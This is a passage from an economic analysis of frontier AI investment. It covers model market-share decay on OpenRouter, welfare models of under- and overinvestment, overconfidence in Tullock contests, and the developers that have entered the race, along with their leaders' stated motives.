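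Financial ties between firms can spread the damage. If a developer fails, a chipmaker that owns part of it stands to lose both a customer and an investment, and may then have trouble meeting its own commitments. Rungcharoenkitkul's network analysis finds that stress in a single firm could spread through such links, and that the risk is higher when the network is more concentrated. This problem is separate from overinvestment, because an industry could build the right amount of capacity and still finance it in a dangerous way.

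How much weight the 1.5 estimate deserves depends on what a dominant position will be worth in 2030, if there is one, and on how much more AI people would use if it were cheaper. Changing only the assumption about usage doubles the estimate. Company accounts and deal announcements show what firms have spent and promised to spend, but they don't show either of these things.

The result also depends on whether users' benefits are counted. A chart in the BIS's annual report, based on a contest model by Rungcharoenkitkul, defines net surplus as revenue minus capex and debt service. That definition leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay. If the working paper uses the same definition to calculate the efficient level of investment, adding users' gains would raise that level and lower the 1.5 figure.

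### How quickly a model loses its customers

Dominant positions are worth competing for only if they last. Zhang and colleagues measured how long customers stay with individual models, using sales on OpenRouter, which resells access to nearly every major developer's models. Customers can switch easily there because they only have to change the model's name in their software.

Zhang and colleagues used archived web pages and the marketplace's own data to reconstruct weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 for 358 model versions from 41 developers. A version doesn't wear out, because its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, are fixed. If its market share falls, customers have probably found something better.

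They estimated revenue by multiplying each version's usage, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), by its list price. They also combined many benchmark results into a single capability score, and counted a version as "frontier" if it scored in the top tenth of those available when it launched.

The median frontier version lost half of its share of OpenRouter revenue in the 12 weeks after a four-week launch period, and 96% within a year. But total paid revenue on OpenRouter rose about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than at the start. OpenRouter grew faster than the largest developers, and if it had grown at their pace, that version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

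How quickly a frontier version loses share also depends on what customers use it for. In programming, which accounts for about half of the classified traffic, a frontier version lost half of its share in nine weeks. In role-play this took about seven months, and in translation its share did not measurably decline.

Newer versions from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how close a substitute customers consider them. Price cuts explain almost none of the loss. If a training run costs between $100 million and $1 billion, a version must reach annualized sales of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to cover that cost.

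This may explain why developers worry so much about running short of compute. A developer without enough chips in the first three months after a launch could miss the period when its new version is most competitive. Underbuilding could then cost several times as much as idle capacity, as in the four-to-one example, although nobody has measured that ratio for AI.

Data, methods and experience carry over from one version to the next, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability over its main rivals shrinks by roughly 40% to 50% a year. Such a lead lasts far longer than a single version but is still short-lived compared with a five-year chip lease. They also found that the revenue a developer gained from pulling ahead did not measurably decline within a year, so customers may be slower to leave a developer than to leave one of its versions.

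### Why rapid obsolescence can go with too little investment

If developers' spending on new versions grows at 50 to 100 log points a year (about 65% to 170%), at least three-quarters of it replaces value they have already lost to competition. Their loss doesn't measure a loss to society, because a version that has lost its customers still works as well as it did when it was released, and most of those customers left because they preferred something newer.

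To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues used a logit model, a standard way of describing how people choose among products. In the model, each buyer weighs a version's capability, its price, and how well it suits the buyer's own task, which is treated as random. Raising a version's capability by one standard deviation multiplies its share relative to the alternatives by about 15. The model also predicts how fast an unchanged version loses share as its rivals improve. Across the 12 uses in the data, the predicted rates were right on average but clearly wrong for translation.

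Suppose one developer makes its model slightly better and its rivals don't change their plans. The developer ignores two effects of its decision. The improvement takes profit from rivals, which makes it look more valuable to the developer than it is overall, and it gives buyers benefits they don't pay for, which makes it look less valuable. Developers invest too much if the first effect is larger and too little if the second is.

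Zhang and colleagues represent the market in early 2026 as three developers with 27% each. The remaining 19% goes to products that earn no profit in the model, such as free or freely downloadable AI models. In a logit model, a developer that improves its product draws customers from every competing product in proportion to that product's market share. The developer's two profit-making rivals hold 54 of the other 73 percentage points, so about 74% of the customers it wins come from them.

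That percentage also determines the answer to the welfare question, because of how prices are set in the model. If developers choose the most profitable prices and every new customer comes from a profit-making rival, the rivals' lost profit equals the benefit that buyers receive but don't pay for. Since about a quarter of new customers come from elsewhere, the rivals' lost profit is only 74% of that benefit. By this calculation, a small improvement in capability is worth 17% more to society than to the developer that makes it.

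The direction of this result comes more from the assumptions than from the data. With logit demand and prices set in this way, the ratio cannot exceed one as long as some customers choose an alternative that earns no profit. Market shares affect only how far below one the ratio falls. It rose from 0.64 before May 2025 to 0.79 afterwards as the alternatives that earn no profit lost market share.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison without the pricing assumption, using separate estimates of profit margins and of how strongly buyers react to price. The ratio then ranges from 0.15 to 0.89. This is better evidence because the ratio could have exceeded one. With an 80% margin, that would happen if a 1% price increase reduced a small developer's sales by more than about 2.3%, but the estimated reductions range from 0.69% to about 2%.

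The lowest of those estimates is hard to believe. If a developer lost only 0.69% of its sales by raising prices 1%, it could make more money by charging more. Expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Zhang and colleagues had no data from randomized price changes, and they say the true response lies within their range but can't be determined exactly.

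OpenRouter is also an unusual part of the market. Its customers are mostly software developers who can switch models at any time. They don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use an AI developer's own app. Large companies probably switch more slowly. App users may switch just as fast, because AI developers usually make the newest model the default.

Another important limit is that the study holds rivals' plans fixed, while developers watch each other closely. In an appendix, firms can respond to each other's release dates, and society would still prefer more frequent releases than competition produces. But for some release costs, this version has no stable solution in which firms follow definite plans.

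The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone other than buyers and sellers. A faster release may be worth more to customers than to the developer and still be a bad idea if the AI is unsafe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms in large enough markets race toward AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value.

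### What would decide between the two estimates

Rungcharoenkitkul agrees with Zhang and colleagues that developers take business from each other and ignore the loss to their rivals. Zhang and colleagues also count the benefits that buyers don't pay for, which turn out to be larger than that loss. Without those benefits, which the BIS chart's definition of surplus excludes, nothing would offset the business stealing, and their model would show too much investment. The two sides could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on every fact about the market.

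The two models also differ in the prize. In Rungcharoenkitkul's contest, firms spend for a chance at one of a few dominant positions, so a small lead can be worth a great deal. In the logit model, a small improvement brings a modest gain in market share that disappears as rivals catch up. The short life of individual versions of AI systems fits the logit model better. A developer's revenue appears to persist after the developer pulls ahead, which is closer to Rungcharoenkitkul's contest, but a year is too short to show whether anyone holds a dominant position.

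Finally, their estimates refer to different investments. Rungcharoenkitkul asks whether the industry as a whole commits too much capital, while Zhang and colleagues ask whether one developer should improve its model a little more, given what the others are doing. The answer to both questions could be yes. Too many developers might buy chips for similar experiments while each has too little incentive to make its model better for users, just as Mankiw and Whinston's model can produce too many firms that each sell too little.

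Suppose a developer spends another $10 billion on compute and earns $11 billion from it, including $8 billion in profit taken from rivals. The developer gains $1 billion but its rivals lose $8 billion, so society is better off only if users gain more than $7 billion beyond what they pay. The rivals' loss and the users' gain can be measured in principle, but no company's accounts report them.

Customer records from several developers could show how much of the new revenue came from customers switching developers and how much from new uses. To estimate users' gains, developers could offer randomly chosen prices to similar customers, including the companies and app subscribers that OpenRouter doesn't cover. A test by a single developer would mainly measure how readily customers switch, the number Zhang and colleagues lack. Rungcharoenkitkul's estimate depends on how total use responds when *every*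 supplier's price changes, and measuring that response would require a shock to the whole market, such as a sudden change in chip costs.

Existing data give only a rough idea of that response. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year while paid revenue on OpenRouter rose steeply. Very elastic demand would produce this pattern and would favor the lower of Rungcharoenkitkul's two estimates. But over the same period, models also became able to do work that they previously couldn't do at any price, which would have raised revenue even if customers cared little about cost.

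## What overestimating one's chances adds to entry and spending

In the Tullock contest described above, five firms that know their odds spend a total of $800 billion competing for a $1 trillion prize. If all five overrated their chances, they would usually spend more, but two overconfident firms would spend less than two realistic ones. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) explains why and also shows that overconfidence always draws more firms into the contest.

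### Firms that count their own dollars twice

In the model, each firm believes its spending is λ times as effective as it really is, where λ is greater than 1. It judges everything else correctly, including the value of the prize and its own costs. If the firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, it believes its chance of winning is λx/(λx + Y) instead of x/(x + Y). When λ is 2, each of five firms with equal budgets believes it has a 33% chance of winning instead of 20%.

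A firm perceives the same chance whether it multiplies its own spending by λ or divides its rivals' spending by λ. The model therefore also covers firms that judge themselves correctly but underrate their rivals, the error that Cain and colleagues considered the main problem in their quiz experiments.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris assume that the firms agree to disagree. Each firm knows that its rivals overrate themselves and predicts their spending correctly, but it trusts its own self-assessment. They cite a survey in which experienced financial managers thought that other managers were likely to be overconfident but did not notice it in themselves. They also cite a laboratory experiment that fits the assumption less well, because most participants believed that other people were unbiased.

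As in the unbiased contest, each firm keeps spending until another dollar seems to add only a dollar to its expected winnings. For a prize worth V, that happens when VλY/(λx + Y)² equals 1. If all n firms are equally overconfident, each spends λ(n − 1)V/(λ + n − 1)². Each believes its chance of winning is λ/(λ + n − 1) and expects a profit of V times the square of that chance.

These results depend only on the number of rivals divided by λ. A firm with four rivals and a λ of 2 therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased firm with two rivals.

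### When confidence raises spending

With a $1 trillion prize and a λ of 2, five firms spend $222 billion each, or $1.11 trillion in total. Each expects to gain $111 billion but loses $22 billion on average, so all five investments fail the expected-loss standard.

If there are only two firms, the same bias reduces each firm's spending from $250 billion to $222 billion, and their total from 50% of the prize to 44%. Each firm believes it has a 67% chance of winning and that spending more would add little to that chance. Since both spend less and their true chances are still equal, their average profit rises from $250 billion to $278 billion.

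A firm expects to gain the most from an extra dollar when it thinks the race is close. Overconfidence leads a firm with poor chances to spend more, because it believes it is nearly level with the rest of the field. If a firm is actually level with its only rival, the same bias makes it believe it is well ahead, so it spends less.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris show that more overconfidence raises spending until λ reaches n − 1, where each firm believes it has a 50% chance of winning, and lowers spending beyond that point. With five firms, spending peaks at $250 billion each when λ is 4. It then declines but stays above the unbiased level until λ reaches 16, when each firm believes it has an 80% chance of winning.

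When many firms compete, even small overestimates of their chances can push their combined spending above the value of the prize. With five firms, this happens once λ exceeds about 1.53, when each firm puts its chance of winning at 28% instead of 20%. With 20 firms, a λ of 1.06 is enough. Four or fewer firms never spend more than the prize in total in this example, however overconfident they are.

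### Nine entrants instead of five

Suppose that entering the contest also costs $40 billion, or 4% of the prize. Five unbiased firms would each make $40 billion before paying that cost, so five can enter and break even. If λ is 2, nine firms are willing to enter, because each will accept twice as many rivals, eight instead of four.

Overconfidence encourages entry by making each firm think it is more likely to win. In a crowded field, it also makes rivals spend more, which makes the contest less attractive. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that the first effect is always larger, so overconfidence increases entry.

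Each of the nine firms spends $160 billion on competing, the same as each of the five unbiased firms, so once entry has adjusted, the bias changes only the number of firms. Together the nine firms spend $1.44 trillion on competing and $360 billion on entering, a total of $1.8 trillion for a $1 trillion prize. Each expects to break even because it believes it has a 20% chance of winning, but its true chance is 11% and it loses $89 billion on average.

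This agrees with Camerer and Lovallo's finding that people who volunteered for a contest of skill entered too often. In the model, excess entry can also make an industry overspend even when no single firm's budget looks unusual.

### Why realistic firms may stay away

If overconfident firms already spend more than the prize is worth, an unbiased firm has no reason to enter, even if entry is free. When the five firms in the example spend $1.11 trillion, a newcomer can expect to win only about 90 cents for its first dollar. The firms that do enter may therefore all be overconfident, even if most potential entrants judged the odds correctly.

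When overconfident and unbiased firms of equal ability compete, the overconfident ones spend more if λ is below (n − 1)². They are then also more likely to win, so the winner of a race with many firms may well have overestimated its chances.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also consider less able firms that wrongly believe they are as good as the best and compete with at least two able firms that judge their own ability correctly. These less able firms spend more than they would if they knew their true ability, but they still spend less than the able firms and win less often.

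### Misjudging the cost or the prize

Other definitions of overconfidence lead to different predictions. In a 2011 model by Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst, an overconfident player underestimates its costs and competes with an unbiased rival. The overconfident player spends more, the rival spends less, and their combined spending rises.

If one of two firms competing for the $1 trillion prize thinks each dollar it spends costs it only 50 cents, it spends $444 billion and its unbiased rival spends $222 billion. If the biased firm instead thinks its spending is twice as effective as it really is, it spends about $228 billion and the rival about $250 billion.

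For any given level of rival spending, a firm making either mistake wants the same competitive strength. The firm that underestimates its costs pays the full price for that strength, while the firm that overestimates its effectiveness buys only half as much and believes it has enough.

A firm can also misjudge what winning is worth. In an earlier version of their paper, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024) describe a two-player model by Ando in which players who overestimate the prize always spend more. A player who underestimates how much its rival values the prize may spend less, because it expects weaker competition.

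The table shows the effect of each mistake when every firm in the linear example makes it and the true prize is $1 trillion. The last column assumes that firms judge the $40 billion entry cost correctly.

| What every firm believes | Total spending, two firms | Total spending, five firms | Firms willing to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | $500 billion | $800 billion | 5 |
| Its spending is twice as effective as it is | $444 billion | $1.11 trillion | 9 |
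| Competing costs half as much as it does | $1 trillion | $1.6 trillion | 5 |
| The prize is worth twice as much as it is | $1 trillion | $1.6 trillion | 7 |

Overestimating the prize increases both entry and spending. Underestimating costs doesn't attract more firms here, because each firm expects its rivals to spend more too, which cancels the apparent saving.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris defend their definition by arguing that entrepreneurs and managers usually understand the stakes and the effort required but overrate their own chances. This argument is harder to accept for frontier AI, where nobody knows what a dominant position will be worth and costs are also uncertain. OpenAI raised its compute target sharply during 2026, either because the work will cost more than it expected or because it now plans to do more.

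The result for two firms also depends on how the contest selects a winner. In a rank-order tournament, each player's output is its ability times its effort, plus luck, and the highest output wins. *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) finds that biased beliefs can make both players work harder in such a tournament, even when they are equally able. This never happens in a Tullock contest between equally able players. The fall from 50% to 44% is therefore weak evidence about any real race between two developers.

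### Overspending in the laboratory

People in contest experiments spend far more than the unbiased model predicts, but overconfidence about ability is probably not the main reason. In the simplest experiments, players buy lottery tickets for a single prize. In the first such study, by Millner and Pratt in 1989, pairs of players competed for $8. The model predicts that each player will spend $2, but on average they spent significantly more.

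*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments and found significant overspending in 28. Median spending was 72% above the predicted level, and in some experiments the average player lost money. In one study that varied the number of players, the excess was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine.

The overspending is too large for Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's model to explain, although it grows with the number of competitors, as they predict. In their model with linear costs, no player spends more than a quarter of the prize, so overconfidence can raise spending by at most 33% with four players and 153% with nine, and it should lower spending with two. The players also have no skill to overrate, because every ticket is equally likely to win.

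Simple mistakes explain part of the overspending. Sheremeta ran four-player contests for a prize of 120 units of experimental money, where the model predicts that each player will spend 22.5. Players who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those limited to 40 spent 21.0. Choosing at random would produce averages of 30 and 20, respectively. But the larger budget also made players richer, which might have made them more willing to spend. A later analysis of the same 30 experiments found that overspending first rises and then falls as players' budgets grow relative to the prize. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Modak Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) revisits these experiments.

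Mistakes also cost little in these games. In a four-player contest, a player who bids twice the predicted amount while the others bid as predicted lowers their own expected earnings by less than 4% of the prize. Players learn only whether they won, so they may not notice the loss.

Many people also seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. At the end of another experiment, Sheremeta offered players a contest with a prize of zero, and more than 40% paid to compete. Those who spent more in this contest had also tended to spend more in the contests with real prizes. Some who paid may have misunderstood the game or felt obliged to bid because the experimenter asked. Other studies in the survey found that players wanted to finish ahead of their rivals, even at some cost to themselves.

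Another explanation is that people give small probabilities too much weight. With the usual estimate of this distortion, each of 15 players would spend about 7% of the prize instead of 6%, but each of two players would spend 13% instead of 25%. So this distortion, like overconfidence, cannot explain why pairs overspend.

Sheremeta argues that wrong guesses about a rival's bid can't explain overspending either. In a two-player contest, a player who expects the rival to bid unusually high or unusually low does best by spending less than predicted. The argument doesn't hold in larger groups, where players who underestimate their rivals' bids should spend more.

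In the experiments Sheremeta surveyed, players spent less when they had earned their money than when the experimenter had given it to them, which suggests that developers may compete harder with investors' money than with their own. Players' spending was also closer to the prediction when each received a share of the prize in proportion to spending. A market that several developers can share may therefore lead to less overspending than one with a single winner.

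### What others learn from overconfident entrants

Overconfident people can benefit others by acting on evidence they would otherwise have ignored. Suppose investors decide one after another whether to back a new technology. Each investor has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier investors did but not their hints.

The first investor follows her hint. If the second investor's hint conflicts with her decision, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin. If both of them invest, the third invests too, even if her own hint is bad, and so does everyone after her. Economists call this an information cascade. The crowd makes the right decision only 75% of the time, according to a formula in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), because later investors' hints never become known.

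Suppose the second investor slightly overrates his hint and follows it instead of tossing a coin. His decision then reveals his hint, and the chance that the crowd ends up right rises to 81%. He loses nothing on average, because the evidence was balanced.

People who are more overconfident will also follow their own hints against stronger evidence and fail more often. In *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (2001), Bernardo and Welch weigh those failures against the information that others gain. The best share of overconfident entrepreneurs depends on the size of the group, how overconfident they are and how accurate their information is. According to *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017), Bernardo and Welch's simulations suggest that only a vanishingly small share is best when overconfidence is extreme.

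The benefit also disappears if everyone dismisses everyone else's information. In *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023) study an endless line of people who underrate the quality of one another's information. They settle on the right choice after a limited number of mistakes if they underrate it mildly, but mistakes continue forever if they underrate it too much.

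These models concern people who are too sure of their information, which is closer to overprecision than to overrating one's ability. If a developer would enter regardless of its evidence, rivals can learn nothing about that evidence from its entry. Its later success or failure can still inform rivals, but only those that have not already made the same bet. Anthropic orders compute so far in advance that a competitor's failure could come too late to change its plans.

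In the earlier example, nine overconfident entrants spend $800 billion more than five unbiased ones. Society gains from the extra entry only if what others learn from it, plus any resulting improvement in AI, is worth more than $800 billion.

### Developers and their budgets

The clearest prediction for frontier AI is that more developers will enter if they overrate their chances. In Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's model, this holds however large the bias is. If the number of developers is fixed, more confidence raises each one's spending only while they all believe they are more likely to lose than to win.

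The effect of overconfidence on spending depends on how many developers compete for the same prize, which may be far fewer than the number that train large models. If only two have a realistic chance of building the leading general-purpose model, overrating their own research teams should make them spend slightly less. With ten competitors, the same overconfidence would raise total spending from 90% of the prize to 149%. Very high spending by only two competitors would therefore be better evidence that they overestimate the prize or underestimate the costs, or that the prize really is enormous, than of overconfidence in their teams.

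It is impossible to tell from budgets alone which of these is happening. Three developers that know their odds would each spend $222 billion on a $1 trillion prize, and so would five that count their own spending twice when estimating their odds. In both cases, each developer would put its chance of winning at 33%. Only the sum of those estimates distinguishes the two cases, at 100% for the three developers and 167% for the five.

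## Who has entered frontier AI and what their leaders say about winning

At least 19 companies with $1 billion or more in backing were trying to build frontier models in late 2026. Their leaders rarely put a number on their chance of winning, so we can't test for overconfidence by adding up their estimates. But their share-offering documents, earnings calls and private emails show several motives for entering, some of which don't depend on expecting to win.

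### Between three developers and more than fifty

*The Warring States Period*, a 2026 essay for investors, counts ten developers working at large scale, five in the US, four in China and one in France. In the table below, OpenAI's funding figure is from Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). Anthropic's total is from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and its valuation is from Garfinkle's *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (2026).

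| Developer | Founded | Money | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | $122 billion in its latest round, at a valuation of $852 billion | GPT |
| Anthropic | 2021 | $141 billion in total, at a valuation of $965 billion | Claude |
| Alphabet | 2010 (DeepMind) | The parent company's cash | Gemini |
| Meta | 2013 (AI lab) | The parent company's cash | Llama, Muse Spark |
| SpaceX | 2023 (xAI) | $20 billion round for xAI, which then merged into SpaceX | Grok |
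| DeepSeek | 2023 | More than $7 billion in its latest round | DeepSeek |
| Moonshot | 2023 | $2 billion in its latest round, at a valuation of $20 billion | Kimi |
| Zhipu | 2019 | Listed company, $4 billion from a share sale | GLM |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Listed company | MiniMax |
| Mistral | 2023 | €1.7 billion in September 2025, at a valuation of €11.7 billion | Mistral |

The essay leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which train their own large models in China, and Amazon and Microsoft, which also train their own and back other developers. These four companies and five newer startups bring the total to 19. A company is counted here only if it trains its own general-purpose models, aims for the frontier and has at least $1 billion from investors or a parent company.

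Of the 19 companies, 16 have released a general-purpose model. Counting only those already at the frontier would leave about three: OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet. This count relies on *The Warring States Period*, which describes Grok 4.5 as not a true frontier model and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as not leading edge, and compares the Chinese models to mid-tier American ones.

A looser rule would bring the total above 50. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 "neolabs", which are researcher-led startups focused on long-term technical breakthroughs. They have raised $40 billion, of which only about $15 billion went to those pursuing general intelligence. Radical is a venture capital firm with stakes in several neolabs, so it has an interest in making the field look active.

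The choice of rule matters because, in Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's model, overconfidence raises spending when many firms compete but can lower it when only two or three do.

### The newest startups

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six of the best-known startups will first have a frontier model. A model counts as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognized index or, when the startup releases nothing, if independent experts judge it to be that good.

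| Startup and founder | Founded | Raised | Released | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | June 2024 | About $8 billion | Nothing | April 2031 |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | Beam 1.0 | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | February 2025 | More than $2 billion | Inkling | January 2032 |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Late 2025 | $1.1 billion | No product | October 2036 |
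| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | August 2026 | First round not closed at launch | No product | January 2038 |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | Late 2025 | About $1 billion | No product | June 2039 |

Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion and Thinking Machines at $12 billion in 2025, and Reflection at $25 billion before its 2026 round. The five startups that have closed a round have together raised about $17 billion, roughly an eighth of what Anthropic has raised.

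These forecasts are very uncertain. The range for Safe Superintelligence runs from November 2027 to July 2039. The forecasts are also a poor fit for some of the startups. LeCun doesn't believe that large language models (systems trained mainly to predict text) will lead to human-level AI, so AMI could achieve its goals without ever appearing on an index of such models.

Still, the startups that have released models are well behind. Beam 1.0 scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index when the fifth-best model scored 54, and Inkling scored 25, according to FutureSearch (2026). Reflection rents computing capacity from SpaceX for $150 million a month, so the $2.13 billion of funding that FutureSearch considers firmly confirmed would cover only about 14 months of rent.

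### Losing the race without losing money

When a developer gives up, a larger company often hires its staff and pays for its technology. Inflection, founded in 2022, raised about $1.5 billion. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection then turned to selling AI services to businesses.

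Adept, also founded in 2022, raised about $415 million to build AI that could operate software. Amazon hired its chief executive and many of his colleagues in June 2024. Two months later Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company that had raised about $190 million, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its app but largely stopped training its own large models.

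S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) followed 14 startups that had looked like front-runners in early 2024. Two years later, nine had stalled. Of the ten best-funded, three had gone bankrupt, lost most of their substance or sold themselves mainly for their staff. S&P Global measured progress roughly, by growth in valuation, so a "stalled" company could still have a decent business.

These exits make it harder to judge whether too many companies have entered. Character.AI did not become a frontier developer, but a buyer paid many times what investors had put in. A founder who expected such an offer could sensibly enter with only a small chance of reaching the frontier. Later startups may be less able to count on one, as Radical Ventures warns that the pool of natural buyers is shrinking.

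Four of the ten large developers, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral, were founded only in 2023. Newcomers therefore seem able to catch up if the cases are chosen from this group, but S&P Global's list would support the conclusion that most cannot.

### Claims to be ahead

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has come close to predicting that Meta will win. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 he called Meta "uniquely positioned to deliver superintelligence to the world" because it could build larger data centers than smaller labs could. But Alphabet and Microsoft were also spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers. Zuckerberg compared Meta with the smaller labs and not with its richest rivals, which looks like the reference-group neglect that Camerer and Lovallo described.

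Other confident statements are weaker evidence. Zuckerberg later told analysts that he was focused on making Meta the leading frontier lab, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*, which is a goal rather than a forecast. According to *SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026), SpaceX described Grok to investors as "among the fastest-advancing frontier models", but a developer that starts far behind can improve fastest without ever taking the lead.

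SpaceX also put its potential AI market at $26.5 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). If that figure is too high, SpaceX has overestimated the market but may not have overestimated its own ability.

Leaders say different things to different audiences. Wang (2026), in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, found that SpaceX's filing was far more cautious about the data centers than Elon Musk's public statements were. Investors can sue a company that hides risks in a prospectus, so its lawyers have reason to list every risk they can think of, while a chief executive on a podcast has more reason to sound certain.

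Private emails are better evidence of what leaders believe than public statements, and some are pessimistic. In December 2018 Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board that year, wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant compared with Google's DeepMind unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. The email became public during his legal dispute with OpenAI. OpenAI later raised far more money, so its success doesn't prove him wrong.

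Several leaders have predicted that other companies will fail. According to Republic World (2025), Zuckerberg said that smaller labs could run out of cash if funding dried up, but that Meta was in no danger of going out of business. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called investors "overexcited about AI", according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg acknowledges possible AI bubble, defends Meta's aggressive investments* (2025). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he expected AI to have three or perhaps four main players, as cloud computing does.

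If Amodei is right, at least ten of the 14 established developers will not be among them. Each of the 14 could therefore correctly predict that most of its rivals will fail. They would be collectively overconfident only if more than four were sure of surviving, and none of these remarks shows that.

Amodei came closer to overplacement when he told Patel that some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the risks they were taking. He may be right, but the financial managers mentioned earlier also saw overconfidence only in others.

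### Fear of being left behind

In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training AI models. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI the following month. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott's worry led to more investment even though he thought Microsoft was behind, which is the opposite of overplacement.

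Leaders of the richest companies have also argued that building too little is worse than building too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. Altman made a similar argument about OpenAI's compute in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 Zuckerberg accepted that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but thought it riskier to plan for superintelligence in five years if it proved possible in three.

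A firm can reach this conclusion without any bias if a shortage would cost it more than idle capacity would. Zuckerberg said on Meta's (2025) third-quarter earnings call that idle capacity would cost Meta relatively little, because its existing business could use the extra compute and, in the worst case, it would stop building for a while and grow into what it had. His argument is partly a defense of the advertising business that pays for the data centers.

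But the cost of a shortage depends on how likely Meta would be to win with enough compute. If enough chips would give it a 25% chance at a $1 trillion prize, a shortage costs it $250 billion on average. If the true chance is 5%, the loss is $50 billion. A company that overrates its researchers will therefore also overestimate the danger of building too little, even if it sounds cautious.

Amodei worries more about building too much. He told Patel that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Because data centers take a year or two to arrange, Anthropic would have to order the compute to support $1 trillion in revenue long before it knew whether it would have enough customers.

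Amodei said that if revenue then reached only $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. Fivefold growth would bring revenue to just $250 billion. He chose to buy enough computing capacity for strong growth but not for tenfold growth, accepting that Anthropic might have to turn customers away.

Its later results show how hard the forecast was. Revenue would have multiplied by 37 over a year at the growth rate of the second quarter of 2026, but by a little over four at the third quarter's rate. A developer would have ordered far more compute by extending the first trend than by extending the second.

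Amodei allowed for a wide range of outcomes, so his reasoning doesn't show overprecision. Anthropic may still have bought more computing capacity than is safe. Kahn puts its commitments at up to $750 billion, including chip leases, and quotes its warning to investors that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet them. Zuckerberg and Amodei may disagree less about AI than about what being wrong would do to their own companies.

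### Keeping someone else from winning

A developer may also enter because it dislikes the likely winner. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". That email also came out in their legal dispute.

Anthropic's founders similarly argued that developers who care about safety have to be at the frontier, where competition on safety will lead rivals to improve theirs, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company now tells investors in its S-1 filing that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

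Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model explains how even selfish firms could reason this way. As UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarizes the argument, a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it raced, so it might as well compete for the prize. Such firms might sincerely welcome rules that slowed everyone down. Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

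None of this requires overconfidence, but overconfidence makes the argument for entering look stronger. Suppose a developer thinks that the most powerful AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if a rival builds it and an 8% chance if the developer builds it. Its entry makes the rivals hurry, which raises the risk from a rival's AI to 10.6%. If the developer has a 20% chance of winning, its entry raises the overall risk from 10% to 10.1%. If it wrongly believes that its chance of winning is 40%, it will calculate that entering lowers the risk to 9.6%, and will enter for the sake of safety.

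The developer could also be wrong about the 8%. People who think they have better judgment than their rivals may overrate how safe their own AI would be, just as others overrate their own engineering.

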